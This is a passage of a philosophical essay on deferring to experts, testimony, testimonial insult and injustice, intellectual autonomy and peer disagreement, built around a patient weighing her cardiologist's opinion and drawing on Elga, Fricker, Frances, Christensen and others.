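The patient may depart from his probability if she knows something he doesn't, but she must give it the weight he would. To move from 0.05 to 0.9, she would need a fact that he would regard as 171 times as likely if her heart is at fault as if it is sound. If he thinks pain on the stairs is only four times as likely if her heart is at fault, she may go up to 0.17. Knowing that he is overconfident can also justify a different figure, as it did with the doctor who was right only half the time when she was 60 per cent sure, but the patient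 would need some evidence of this beyond his disagreement with her.

The rule applies to each claim separately, so failing to treat someone as an expert on one question is much less than demoting them. It is also not always a fault. Elga thinks complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised cases, partly because nobody should be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers. The patient's probability of 0.08 differs by 0.03 from the one the rule requires, and this may only reflect a sensible doubt about whether she has found the right doctor.

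She can also comply with the rule by keeping her credence of 0.9 and withdrawing her judgement that the cardiologist is the better judge of the claim. Bokros reads the rule as a requirement on a pair of attitudes: if she judges that he is the better judge of a claim, she should adopt his credence in it. The rule doesn't determine whether she should withdraw that judgement or move to 0.05.

### Who deserves this treatment

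The patient can follow the rule only if she knows the cardiologist's credence. He is more likely to say "I'm not worried about your heart" than "five per cent", and to calm her he may sound surer than he is. If a second cardiologist says 0.3, she also can't match both. Bokros would have her follow whichever of them she thinks is the better judge. If she can't tell which is better and they have the same evidence, she should take the average, which is 0.175.

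It is harder to say who should have this influence over her. Elga divides the problem of advice into two questions: how far to trust an adviser's judgement, and what to do with the advice once you have decided that. He doesn't answer the first, which he thinks is enormous and different for dentists, mathematics professors and gossiping neighbours. Even when he argues against downgrading people merely because they disagree with you, he assumes you have already rated their judgement.

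The mathematics cannot establish how good a judge someone is, because it only relates one set of credences to another. If a patient is certain that a healer who diagnoses people by looking at their irises is the best judge of hearts, she can follow the rule fully by matching every credence about her own heart to his.

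## The view that refusing to believe someone can wrong them

The patient could match her credences to a thermometer's reading as easily as to her cardiologist's opinion, but only the cardiologist might mind if she doesn't believe him. Some philosophers think he could then have a complaint against her, and that this complaint helps explain what it is to take someone's word.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in her 1979 essay *What Is It to Believe Someone?* that "it is an insult and it may be an injury not to be believed". J. L. Austin had made a similar remark in 1946 about refusing to accept someone's "I know" or "I promise". Hazlett (2017) starts from both remarks and asks why refusing to believe people can insult them.

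### Believing a person

Anscombe distinguishes believing a person from believing that what the person says is true. If the cardiologist tells the patient that her pulse is 72 when she has just counted it herself, she believes what he says, but not on his word. Even believing something *because* someone says it isn't always believing them. Suppose a man who wants her to miss her appointment tells her that the clinic is upstairs. She knows that he is lying and that he mistakenly thinks the clinic is downstairs, so she concludes from his statement that it is upstairs.

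Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, bases a theory of testimony on believing the speaker. A footprint is evidence that someone walked by, whether or not anyone meant to leave it. When a speaker tells you something, they freely take responsibility for its being true, and Moran thinks this gives you a different kind of reason to believe it from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view. Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, compare an assurance to a promise, since someone who relied on it can feel betrayed if they find it was false. They also explain that, for Moran, whether an assurance is a *good* reason to believe depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is reliable.

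Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it in their presence. On his definition, a speaker sincerely tells you that *p* if she asserts *p* intending you to gain a prima facie entitlement to believe it by recognising that intention, and you do recognise it. The entitlement is prima facie because other information can defeat it. The cardiologist has therefore told the patient about her heart as soon as she understands that he is offering her this entitlement, but the exchange is complete only when she accepts it. Hinchman thinks this explains why we say "She tried to tell him but he wouldn't listen" about a man who heard every word.

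McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, develops Zagzebski's suggestion about responsibility. When a speaker tells you something, he takes on part of the responsibility for whether you formed the belief properly, and you hand that part over to him by believing him. If the patient's sister asks her how she can be sure that her heart is fine, the patient can say, "Ask the cardiologist." Nobody can hand responsibility to a thermometer or a satnav, so whether anyone can slight an AI system by disbelieving it may depend on whether it can bear responsibility.

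The speaker also has to tell you something. Zagzebski describes following a group of people to a lecture because they seem to know where the room is, and she treats their belief as authoritative. McMyler disagrees, because the group hasn't told her anything. Similarly, if the patient read the cardiologist's opinion over his shoulder, she would know what he believed, but he would not have taken responsibility to her for it.

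McMyler thinks responsibility may explain authority better than preemption does. For Raz, a preemptive reason is a reason not to *act* on certain other reasons. A firefighter whose chief orders her off the roof has a reason not to act on her own opinion that she should stay. But evidence bears on whether a claim is true, and believing something for a particular reason is not a claim, so McMyler tentatively concludes that there are no preemptive reasons for belief in Raz's sense. Grundmann could reply with his example of widgets under a red light. Evidence that the widgets' appearance is a poor guide to their colour supports a claim, and it is also a reason to stop relying on how they look.

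### Being mistaken and not being worth believing

Hinchman imagines a woman who tells a man that it is noon because he looks as if he needs to know. If he sees no reason at all to believe her, he slights her. If he had overheard her telling someone else and disregarded it, he would not necessarily have slighted her, because she hadn't invited him to trust her. He also doesn't slight her if he doubts only her watch because he saw her unknowingly bang it against a lamp-post. Hinchman adds that a slight is a failure to recognise someone and need not be an insult.

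Thinking someone is mistaken is therefore different from refusing to take their word. A patient who tells her cardiologist, "I think you're mistaken, because I never told you about the stairs," can still treat his word as a reason, even if she thinks her own evidence defeats it. On Hinchman's account, she does not slight him, but a patient who gives his word no weight at all does, because she has refused to recognise him as someone worth believing.

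Malcolm, in *How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why the hearer disbelieves. Malcolm thinks that disbelief is insulting when it rests on a judgement that the speaker is incompetent or insincere, whether or not the speaker ever finds out. Suppose a friend who checked a team's website yesterday tells you that they play on the 7th, but this morning you saw that the club had moved the match to the 8th. You can tell him that he is wrong without insulting him. But if he tells you, correctly, that einsteinium is a synthetic element, and you don't believe him because he often makes things up to sound clever, you do insult him.

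If Malcolm is right in *Testimonial Insult* (2018), the patient can disagree with her cardiologist about this pain without insulting him, but she insults him if she stops trusting him about hearts. Even then, she may not wrong him. Anscombe thought that a teacher is usually right to be irritated when her pupils don't believe her, but that she has no complaint if what she told them was false. Malcolm replies that pupils who correctly judge their science teacher to be incompetent still insult her, though she cannot complain. Hazlett, whom Malcolm quotes, thinks that doubting someone is an insult only when the doubt is unreasonable. Malcolm and Hazlett differ over the word "insult", but neither gives a bad teacher grounds for complaint.

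However, Anscombe's remark about the teacher cannot be quite right. Suppose pupils who despise a good teacher dismiss everything she tells them, including the one date she gets wrong. They are right to doubt the date, but only by luck, and they treat her as badly then as when she is right.

Hinchman's account also applies to people who believe what they hear. He thinks a hearer misuses his position if he treats something a speaker told him as if he had merely overheard it. Suppose the patient adopts the cardiologist's credence of 0.05 only because she has calculated that verdicts like his are usually right. She agrees with him but treats him much as she would a thermometer, so she has declined his invitation to trust him. The patient who disagrees because of the stairs may show him more trust. Still, it is hard to see why a cardiologist should mind being useful in this way. A husband might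 mind if his wife believed him about where he had been only after calculating how often he lied. Keren's idea that trust means lowering your guard also fits a marriage better than a medical consultation.

### Prejudice and credibility

In her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a more serious wrong, which she calls testimonial injustice. It happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. As Malcolm explains, the hearer may miss out on knowledge, and he also wrongs the speaker, in Fricker's words, "in her capacity as a knower". Fricker does accept that when we know nothing about a speaker, we have to judge her by generalisations, for instance that family doctors are usually reliable about medicine.

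The patient can suffer a testimonial injustice when she is the authority. Suppose she tells a doctor in the emergency department that her pain comes on when she climbs stairs. He would be 95% confident of this if a man had told him, but he is only 70% confident because he thinks women exaggerate. He has treated her unjustly, even though he still thinks she is probably right. Another doctor, who has no such prejudice, disbelieves her when she says the pain began on Monday, because the hospital has a recording of her calling about it on Sunday. He hasn't committed a testimonial injustice. The injustice is giving her less credibility out of prejudice, whether or not the hearer ends up believing her.

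On Fricker's account, the injustice requires prejudice, so a doctor who trusted the patient too little because her file contained another person's notes would have made an innocent mistake. Experts can suffer this injustice too. The patient would wrong her cardiologist if she ignored him because he had a foreign accent.

Malcolm thinks that we don't insult young children or very drunk people by ignoring what they tell us, because we don't treat them as sources of knowledge and so don't accuse them of failing. This is hard to reconcile with Hinchman's account, on which giving someone's word no weight at all is the clearest kind of slight. Hinchman's account seems more plausible in the case of a six-year-old who saw who broke a window and finds that no adult will consider what she says.

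### A duty to defer to marginalised speakers

Pearlman and Williams argue that people outside an oppressed social group sometimes have a duty to believe its members when they speak about their own experience. Their main example is a nonbinary customer who tells a restaurant owner that her all-gender bathroom sign, which shows a mermaid, is harmful and should come down, but doesn't explain why. They think the owner has a prima facie duty to defer, which is a real duty that stronger considerations can override.

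They say that a hearer has good reason to believe a speaker when three conditions hold:

1. The hearer justifiably believes that the speaker has more relevant expertise.
2. The hearer has no good overriding reason against the claim.
3. The hearer should trust the speaker on this issue.

The owner also has moral reasons to believe the customer. If she refuses, she may fail to respect either what the customer knows or the customer's standing to make moral claims on her. She would also repeat a long history of ignoring people like the customer. Pearlman and Williams think the evidence and the moral reasons together create a duty, even if neither is enough alone.

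They also distinguish deferring in belief from deferring in action. Someone playing a game has two seconds to disarm a bomb, and her teammates, who have the manual but often misread it, tell her to press the red button. She should press it, even if she doesn't believe them. Or suppose a friend who once lied about a related matter says that a teacher molested her at school. The hearer may not have enough reason to believe her, but should still comfort her and warn her if a film contains sexual violence. Someone can also defer in belief but not in action. He may sincerely believe an activist who says that people should challenge their relatives' racist remarks, but say nothing when his ninety-year-old grandmother makes one at Christmas.

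This distinction makes the duty much easier to accept. Changing a sign costs little, so the owner may have good reason to change it even if she is only 40 per cent confident that the customer is right. She can do so without pretending to be more confident than her evidence allows.

The most common objection is that people who defer on moral questions don't understand why what they have learned is true. If an employee asks why the sign is coming down, the owner can only say that a customer assured her it was offensive. Pearlman and Williams reply that the owner can never fully understand, because she hasn't lived as a nonbinary person. But she does understand something, since she can tell that the customer's objection is about how people treat those who are nonbinary. She can also read about the subject afterwards, as long as she isn't just looking for ways to undermine what the customer told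 her.

Their reply works better for some parts of the customer's claim than for others. The customer probably knows much more than the owner about how such signs affect nonbinary people. But whether the owner should take the sign down also depends on how much those effects should count against other considerations, and the customer's experience alone doesn't settle that.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries that people who defer will listen only to those who happen to be in the room, who may be luckier or more privileged than the rest of their group. Pearlman and Williams answer that hearers should seek out other members of the group. If equally trustworthy speakers disagree, the owner has no duty to defer to any one of them. If most of the group disagrees with the customer, the owner should at least suspend judgement. These answers are sensible, but they make the duty much weaker than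 the example of the sign suggests, because the owner may have to ask several people before she knows whom to believe.

### Whether an assurance is a reason to believe

Suppose the cardiologist tells the patient that her heart is sound, and her daughter overhears from behind the curtain. He has given his assurance only to the patient. But if he is right in 95 such cases out of 100, and the two women know nothing else, both should be about 95 per cent confident that the heart is sound. If he is no better than chance, neither has any reason to believe him, however solemnly he speaks.

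Lackey thinks this leaves defenders of the assurance view with a dilemma. An assurance from an unreliable speaker may create a relationship between two people, but gives no reason to think the claim is true. If defenders add that the speaker must be reliable, his reliability provides the reason, and the daughter can use that reason as well as her mother can.

According to Pearlman and Williams, Moran replies that the daughter runs an extra risk, because the cardiologist might have been joking and has assured only the patient that he wasn't. This is true, but it makes little difference if the daughter can hear that he is serious. The patient does gain something her daughter doesn't, since, as Hinchman points out, you can demand reasons from someone who has told you something and complain that he misled you if he has none. Knowing that the patient can do this may make the cardiologist more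 careful, which would improve the daughter's evidence too. Lackey therefore seems right that the assurance isn't an extra reason to believe, though it does determine who may hold the cardiologist to account.

### Whether anyone can owe belief

Pearlman and Williams use moral reasons to turn a belief the owner *may* hold into one she *ought* to hold. Malcolm examines a similar argument that we sometimes have a moral reason not to refuse to believe people. Its premises are that we have a moral reason to avoid an attitude if it insults someone, and that refusing to believe people sometimes insults them.

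Many philosophers object that only evidence can support a belief. If the patient's doubts hurt the cardiologist so much that he wept, she would have a reason to comfort him, but no more reason to think that her heart was sound. She also can't believe him just by deciding to. *Anscombe on Belief*, an essay on the philosophy site The Virtue Blog, discusses Anscombe's distinction between motives and grounds. Someone with a powerful mentor may be inclined to believe things just because the mentor says them. The mentor's influence is a motive for the belief, but not a ground for thinking it true.

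Malcolm argues that even if there are moral reasons for belief, hearers seldom need them, because usually either the speaker's word already provides enough evidence or the hearer can avoid the insult by acting differently. He doesn't try to refute the objection, and he thinks moral reasons have an important bearing on what to believe in some cases.

Another reply is that we owe people a fair hearing rather than belief. The patient can listen to the cardiologist, tell him about the stairs and ask what he makes of them. She can also try to notice whether a prejudice is lowering her opinion of him. She can choose to do these things in a way that she can't choose to believe him. This reply also fits Fricker's account, since the prejudiced doctor in the emergency department wronged his patient before he reached a conclusion about her pain.

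A fair hearing requires the listener to let the speaker finish and to give her word as much weight as it deserves. If someone reliable reports an assault and the listener has no evidence against what she says, judging her fairly will lead him to believe her, and he will do so because of the evidence. A fair hearing therefore offers her more than it may seem to, because letting her finish and then saying, "I listened carefully, but I don't believe you," would not be enough.

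A patient who hears her cardiologist out but stays 0.9 confident in her own view because she is frightened may not have insulted him, since she doesn't think he is incompetent or lying. She isn't prejudiced against him either. But she has given his word far too little weight, and her mistake matters much more for her health than for his feelings.

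## The view that you may think for yourself against people who know more

None of the views so far lets the patient stay 0.9 confident merely because she prefers to make up her own mind. Yet many people admire those who make up their own minds. Philosophers often disagree with colleagues they regard as much better than themselves, and they encourage their students to do the same.

In *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade* (2010), Frances asks when people are to blame for disagreeing with someone who knows more. His example is his own disagreement with David Lewis, a leading twentieth-century metaphysician, about a claim in metaphysics. Frances admits that Lewis was much better than he is at such questions and had thought far more about this one, but he still says Lewis was wrong.

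### Disagreeing with your betters

Frances calls Lewis his epistemic superior. Someone is your superior on a claim only if they meet seven conditions:

1. They are generally better informed than you about the topics surrounding the claim.
2. They have more raw intelligence.
3. They have investigated the claim for longer and in more depth.
4. They have investigated the surrounding topics for longer and in more depth.
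5. They are at least as careful as you.
6. They are no more biased than you on the matter.
7. They have understood, and fairly and thoroughly evaluated, all your significant evidence and reasons.

Frances's *renegade* keeps a belief even though she knows that her superiors on the question reject it. Under the seventh condition, the cardiologist isn't the patient's superior on the cause of this pain until he has considered what happens on the stairs.

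A superior in this sense also doesn't have to be more reliable than you. In a field as hard as philosophy, the people who know most may still usually be wrong. So Frances asks the renegade to stop believing the claim, or at least become much less confident in it, but unlike Zagzebski, he doesn't require her to adopt her superiors' view.

Renegades can point out that their superiors make mistakes, but Frances replies that renegades make them too, and probably more. He imagines a philosopher who reaches a view by flawless reasoning and then reads a poll in which 98 of his 100 superiors reject it, along with 392 of 400 philosophers about as good as he is. Frances thinks the philosopher should give up the view, even though he did nothing wrong in reaching it, because the poll is strong evidence that he has missed or underrated some powerful evidence against it. Frances doesn't think refusing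 would be a grave fault, and compares it to denting a parked car on a snowy street and driving off.

Frances defends two theses. The unfavourable one is that a renegade who keeps her belief is blameworthy unless her case is of an exempt kind. The favourable one is that there *might* be four or more exempt kinds.

The first kind involves *undefended assumptions*. Suppose you trace your whole disagreement with Lewis to one basic assumption, which he accepts and you reject. He admits that his case depends on it and that he can't defend it, and the same is true of every other superior who rejects your view. You may then be blameless, though Frances isn't sure, and Frances thinks that people rarely do the work needed to find out whether they are in this position.

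In cases of *forgiving percentages*, the people who know more than you side with you by about ten to one. Frances imagines three eminent philosophers who deny that there are chairs and thirty who disagree with them. You can infer that the three have probably made a mistake, unless you know that they are far better philosophers than the thirty. This inference is sensible, but it gives little support to thinking for yourself, because you are relying on the thirty.

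Frances calls the third kind *fragile blamelessness*. You think Lewis must have slipped on this occasion, as everyone sometimes does. This can excuse you as long as you have never considered what would follow if you said it every time you disagreed with him. You would have to believe that you, an average philosopher, had avoided mistakes on question after question where Lewis had not. You lose the excuse once you see how unlikely that is, which takes only a moment's thought. A patient who tells herself that all doctors make mistakes has the same excuse and can lose it just as easily.

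The last kind is *extreme reliability*. Six friends split a bill of $288. You carefully work out on paper that each owes $48, but Joe, who has been just as careful, gets $46. Before he spoke, you would have said he was as likely as you to be right. Frances thinks you may now conclude that the mistake is his, because you can be surer that you are sober and alert than that he is. You could reason in much the same way even if Joe taught mathematics. Like the case of the comet, this exemption doesn't help the patient.

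Frances later revised his position. In *Philosophical Renegades* he writes that the earlier essay had "major flaws", including an imprecise argument. He now holds that a renegade about a highly theoretical claim is unjustified as well as blameworthy. He allows that someone who goes on believing she has hands, although brilliant philosophers deny that any composite objects exist, may be justified and may even know that she has them, but he thinks her belief still has some serious defect.

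Frances also describes an amateur who learned at school that Jupiter has fewer than ten moons. She hears that astronomers now think it has over 200, but she finds this absurd and keeps her old belief. He thinks she would not *know* that there are fewer than ten, even if the astronomers turned out to be wrong. Another amateur with the same evidence, in a country the new theory hasn't reached, could still know it. So a person can lose knowledge by learning what the experts think.

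### Rejecting a consensus

In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, Frances turns from individual superiors to whole fields. He calls a view a minority view if the specialists who reject it outnumber those who accept it by about four to one, in a field with hundreds of specialists. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 59 per cent thought that free will is compatible with determinism. Another 14 per cent accepted libertarianism, the view that we have free will and determinism is false, and 12 per cent denied that we have free will. Frances counts the last two as minority views, or close to it.

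A philosopher who learns that her view is in the minority can ignore the fact, but then she ignores strong evidence. She can say that her view is more certain than any argument against it, as Moore did in reply to sceptics. That works for "There are trees in North America", but hardly for libertarianism. Or she can explain the survey away. Frances considers five explanations:

- She has conclusive evidence that most of the specialists lack or have misjudged.
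- The very best specialists agree with her.
- Most of the specialists who seem to disagree with her don't really do so.
- Some bias or selection effect has badly distorted the field's judgement.
- She is a better judge of this question than nearly all the specialists who reject her view.

Frances thinks each of these explanations is usually false, and that people seldom have good reason to believe it. His most interesting argument is about bias. Suppose ten average philosophers hold thirty minority views between them, and in half of these cases bias has led the specialists to reject what the available evidence supports. The profession must then be terrible at judging evidence, and since the ten belong to it too, it is hard to see how they judged so well. This is a good reply to insiders who often blame bias, but it is less effective against someone who has separate evidence of bias, such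 as records of who paid for the research. Frances also admits that how often the explanations are true is an empirical question, and he relies partly on his own experience to answer it.

He does explain why a dissenter can feel reasonable. A man hears a bump in the night and decides, without good reason, that an intruder is either upstairs or downstairs. He finds nobody upstairs and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. The inference is fine, but he has no good reason to believe its conclusion. Similarly, someone who already believes, without good reason, that her evidence is conclusive can make a reasonable inference when she keeps her view after reading the survey.

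### What a person gains by thinking for herself

The *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy quotes Elizabeth Fricker's (2006) description of a supposed ideal, a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker doesn't recommend this ideal to human beings. It might suit a being with much greater powers, but people can't check everything for themselves, as Hardwig argued. Fricker thinks it is rational to defer to someone you recognise as better placed to know.

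More modest kinds of autonomy are easier to defend. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) calls people autonomous if they want to see and evaluate the reasons for themselves, even if others supply those reasons. He describes Dana, a logic student whose professor tells her that a certain rule never leads from truth to falsehood. She knows this but doesn't see why it is so until she works it out one night. She then has understanding, which her professor could not give her just by telling her the answer.

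She can also respond better to new information. Matheson's Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. He then hears that a set of studies was seriously flawed. He doesn't know whether his source relied on those studies, so he can't tell what the news means for his belief, as he could if he had looked into the evidence himself.

Even an unsuccessful attempt can be worthwhile. A student who spends a summer on the problem of personal identity may not solve it, but she will understand the debate better and may become humbler about her own abilities.

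In *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, Hazlett illustrates how much people want to see things for themselves. Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a mathematician has secretly settled the question, and you win a raffle to learn the answer. She can tell you, or you can take a serum that lets you follow the proof just as quickly. Hazlett expects that many people would choose the serum. He argues that this preference, though it might look selfish, benefits society, and he appeals to the reliability and legitimacy of elections.

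### What the group gains

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for the social value of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the grounds for their own opinion and hold it as a dead dogma. Mill thought we could not be as sure of Newton's physics as we are if nobody had been free to question it.

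The French mathematician Condorcet proved a result in 1785 that shows how independent judgement can help a group that votes. Suppose councillors must decide whether an old bridge is safe. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any one of them:

| Number of councillors | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
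| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

According to the Condorcet jury theorem, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of a council of 25 would be right about 15 per cent of the time.

A council loses the advantage of majority voting if enough members copy the same colleague. Suppose two of the five councillors always vote as a third does. These three form a majority, so the other two never affect the result, and the council is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as one person alone. In a council of 25, twelve members copying a thirteenth would have the same effect.

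A group can be right less often if its members all copy someone who knows more than each of them. Suppose an engineer is right about bridges 80 per cent of the time, and each of 25 councillors is right 60 per cent of the time. The council is right 85 per cent of the time if the councillors vote independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if they all vote as the engineer advises. Still, a councillor who wants a true belief before the vote should believe the engineer, who is right more often than any one councillor.

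So the councillor can vote on her own judgement, which is better for the council, and still believe the engineer, which is better for her. After the vote, she should weigh the result together with the engineer's opinion. If the engineer's errors are independent of the councillors', a vote of 15 to 10 against the engineer would just outweigh the engineer's opinion, but a vote of 14 to 11 would not.

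### Keeping two records

The councillor needs to know both what she now believes and what she would believe if she ignored the engineer's opinion. *Independent impressions*, a 2021 post by Michael Aird, recommends keeping track of both. Your independent impression, or unaided view, is roughly what you would believe if you gave no weight to the fact that other people hold their beliefs. It can still include their *reasons*, as far as you know them. Your overall belief counts their opinions too. According to the entry *independent impression* on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, Gregory Lewis independently drew the same distinction, calling the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

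If the cardiologist explains to the patient why the ECG suggests that her heart isn't the problem, her unaided view that it is might fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Her overall belief might match the cardiologist's 0.05, because she also takes into account that someone with his training reached that figure. If her sister asks what she thinks, she can report both numbers.

Without a record of people's initial opinions, you can mistake one opinion for several. Frances imagines a poll of 100 people who are better placed than you to judge some claim. Eighty are 50 per cent confident in it, as you are, and the other twenty, who are better judges than the eighty, are 90 per cent confident. You and the eighty read the poll and all become 70 per cent confident. A second poll then shows the eighty at 70 per cent. You shouldn't raise your confidence again, because the eighty were only responding to evidence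 you already had. If you had seen only the second poll, you might have taken their answers for independent judgements.

You can also defend a claim without fully believing it. Frances sees nothing wrong with a "research renegade", who bases her work on an assumption that her superiors reject, as long as she doesn't believe it. She can follow an argument without accepting its conclusion. Frances takes this approach to one of his own principles, which is roughly that you would be blameworthy if you came to believe something and were thereby a renegade of a non-exempt kind. If enough of his superiors rejected the principle, then by its own standard he shouldn't believe it. He suspends judgement on it, partly because such puzzles make him wary, but still follows it as a rule of thumb.

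Medicine allows less freedom. Frances considers a doctor who prefers treatment A, although 98 per cent of the colleagues she regards as better judges of the case prefer B. Because a life is at stake, she shouldn't act on her own belief. She may reasonably give treatment B while withholding judgement about which is better.

Readers may assume that researchers believe what they publish. Buckwalter (2022) describes a norm that researchers should at least believe their central thesis, and notes that it is tempting to think several fields accept it. If readers expect this, a research renegade who doesn't mention her doubts may mislead them. She can avoid this by adding a sentence saying that she thinks the idea is worth pursuing but probably false.

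### Pure moral questions

Many people who would take a friend's word on other subjects think deference is out of place in ethics. Hazlett, in *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries*, gives the example of asking a friend who knows about football which country won the 1994 World Cup. Nobody minds if you simply believe her when she says Brazil. But suppose a woman learns that she has an inherited heart condition, and wonders whether she must warn a brother who has asked never to hear from her again. She and a friend agree on all the facts. She thinks she is free to stay silent, but her friend, whose moral judgement she trusts more than her own, thinks she must tell him.

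Alison Hills argues that the woman should not simply defer. She presses the objection about lack of understanding that Pearlman and Williams faced, and adds that acting well requires grasping why an action is right. Sarah McGrath finds moral deference odd in a way that deference about football isn't. One possible explanation is that we have no independent way to check who judges moral questions well, whereas we can check a forecaster against the next day's weather. On the other side, Paulina Sliwa points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, for instance when they suspect self-interest is affecting their judgement. David Enoch argues that if you know someone else is more likely to be right, following your own judgement increases the risk that you will wrong other people.

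Enoch's argument about action is hard to resist, since the woman's brother could die if she is wrong. Hills identifies a real loss, but the woman can warn her brother and then try to understand why warning him was right. McGrath's point may give her reason to doubt that her friend is the better judge. If she has no such doubt, the point gives her no reason to believe the opposite of what her friend says.

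### Whether these benefits make a belief rational now

Matheson concedes that the benefits he describes count only against *mere* deference, in which you take the expert's answer and never think about the question, and not against deference in general. Dana believed her professor throughout. If she had refused to believe him until she saw the point for herself, she would have understood no more and would have spent some time without a true belief. In the serum case, too, the winner could ask for the answer first and still enjoy the proof.

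The social benefits don't require her to disbelieve experts either. The council gains when councillors vote independently, whatever they believe, and a field gains when somebody develops an unpopular idea, whether or not that person believes it.

Mill's view is harder to answer. He thought people should hear opinions from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, although he would accept a skilful devil's advocate if no believers were left. He may be right. People often work harder for an idea they believe in, and a society in which nobody believed anything unlikely might make fewer discoveries. But society's reason to want some people to hold such beliefs doesn't give those people any evidence that the beliefs are true.

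Someone could reply that rational belief doesn't depend only on evidence. The philosopher Miriam McCormick largely agrees that beliefs should rest on good evidence, but thinks this is because truth has practical value, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to her book *Believing Against the Evidence*. If so, a large enough benefit of another kind might sometimes justify a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Even then, the believer could not use that benefit to answer the question she started with.

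## Whether a claim can discredit the person who makes it

The patient could also keep her belief by deciding that her cardiologist isn't the better judge. She could argue that a good cardiologist would have seen that her heart is at fault, and since this one didn't, he isn't a good cardiologist. If this reasoning is sound, nobody ever needs to defer to a person they disagree with, because the disagreement shows that the person is no authority. But some claims do count against the people who make them, and she should stop trusting her cardiologist if, for example, he told her to treat the pain by swallowing nails.

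### Demoting people for disagreeing

Elga argues that you may not conclude that someone is a worse judge than you merely because they disagree with you. Suppose you and a friend watch many two-horse races, and at the start you think you are equally good at seeing which horse has won. You each write down the winners without learning the official results, then compare lists and find that you disagree about 100 races. If it were reasonable to be 70 per cent confident each time that the mistake was hers, you could expect to have been right about 70 of these races and your friend about 30, and conclude that you are much the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, because you have only compared her answers with your own. He calls it bootstrapping, and compares it to proving that your colour vision is reliable by looking at red walls and noting each time that they look red.

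The argument holds no matter who did better. Even if your list is far more accurate than hers, comparing the two gives you no evidence of this. The argument also applies to people you think are better judges than you are. If the patient believed beforehand that her cardiologist would be right in nine out of ten of their disagreements, she should think he is probably right in this one.

Elga does allow you to take account of the circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you might be 80 per cent confident that she is the one who is wrong when you disagree on a hot day. You could have said so before either of you had considered the question. The patient's evidence about the stairs, by contrast, is a reason to ask the cardiologist what he makes of it, as one would ask Elga's guru, not a reason to think less of him.

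Elga's view is less convincing when people disagree about many related questions. He imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether rights matter in ethics. Elga concludes that Ann doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and needn't give her opinion equal weight. But Ann's only evidence that Beth is wrong about souls and rights may be that Beth disagrees with her. If comparing lists can't show who is the better judge of horse races, it is hard to see how comparing opinions about souls could show who is the better judge of abortion. People who discount their opponents' opinions this way can end up in an echo chamber, trusting only those who agree with them.

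### Setting your own reasoning aside

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen generalizes the objection to bootstrapping into a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, when you decide whether to revise your belief in light of someone else's, you must judge how much credit their belief deserves without relying on the reasoning behind your own. This rules out the argument "She denies it, but it's true, so she is wrong and I can ignore her", which a layperson could otherwise use against any number of experts.

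Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends add a 20 per cent tip, split the total and round up to the nearest dollar, all in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past and checked with a calculator, each has been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely. Neither can dismiss the other's answer by pointing to their own calculation, because the calculation is what they disagree about.

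This verdict seems wrong when the discrepancy is enormous. In a version of Christensen's example that Grundmann discusses, five friends share a bill of €242 and Paul says each owes €450. Nobody at the table would think €450 as likely to be right as €48. But they can reject Paul's answer without relying on their own division, because one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill.

Elga gives another answer for a case in which you calculate $28 and your friend calculates $280. Before doing the sum, you would have agreed that if her answer struck you as insane, she was probably wrong. You can therefore favour your own answer without bootstrapping. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has had to back down about half the time in past disagreements of this kind, you should think that you are both equally likely to be right, however absurd her answer seems.

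Independence is harder to defend in cases like Frances's split bill, where the discrepancy is small but you have been extremely careful. You get $43 every time you check, while your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, gets $45. Many people think you may remain confident, apparently because you know the answer is $43. Christensen agrees that you may, but his reason, like Frances's, is that you are surer of your own state than of your friend's. Careful checkers almost never disagree, so something odd has probably happened, and you can rule out joking or being drunk for yourself but not for your friend. This reasoning doesn't mention $43, and you could have written it down before the bill arrived.

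Knowing that you aren't joking wouldn't help in a disagreement over mental arithmetic, where the most likely explanation is an ordinary slip and you can't rule out that you made it. The patient is in a similar position. She knows that she isn't joking, but her cardiologist almost certainly isn't either. Most likely, one of them has misjudged a medical question, and she has far less training than he does.

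Christensen holds that you need to revise your belief only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least about as well placed as you are. He imagines a man in a tinfoil hat who says that most people are deluded, and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. The man rejects nearly everything you believe, so if you set aside what he disputes, as Independence requires, you have almost nothing left with which to show that you are the better judge. On Christensen's view you don't have to show this, because you have no good independent reason to think the man is as well placed as you are. The patient has plenty of reason to think this of her cardiologist.

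### Reasoning that is in fact correct

Kelly argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that peers who disagree need not both give way. Once you have thoroughly examined the evidence, he says, it can still be reasonable to keep your belief even though a peer disagrees. Elga calls this the right-reasons view because it lets the person who has reasoned correctly rely on that reasoning.

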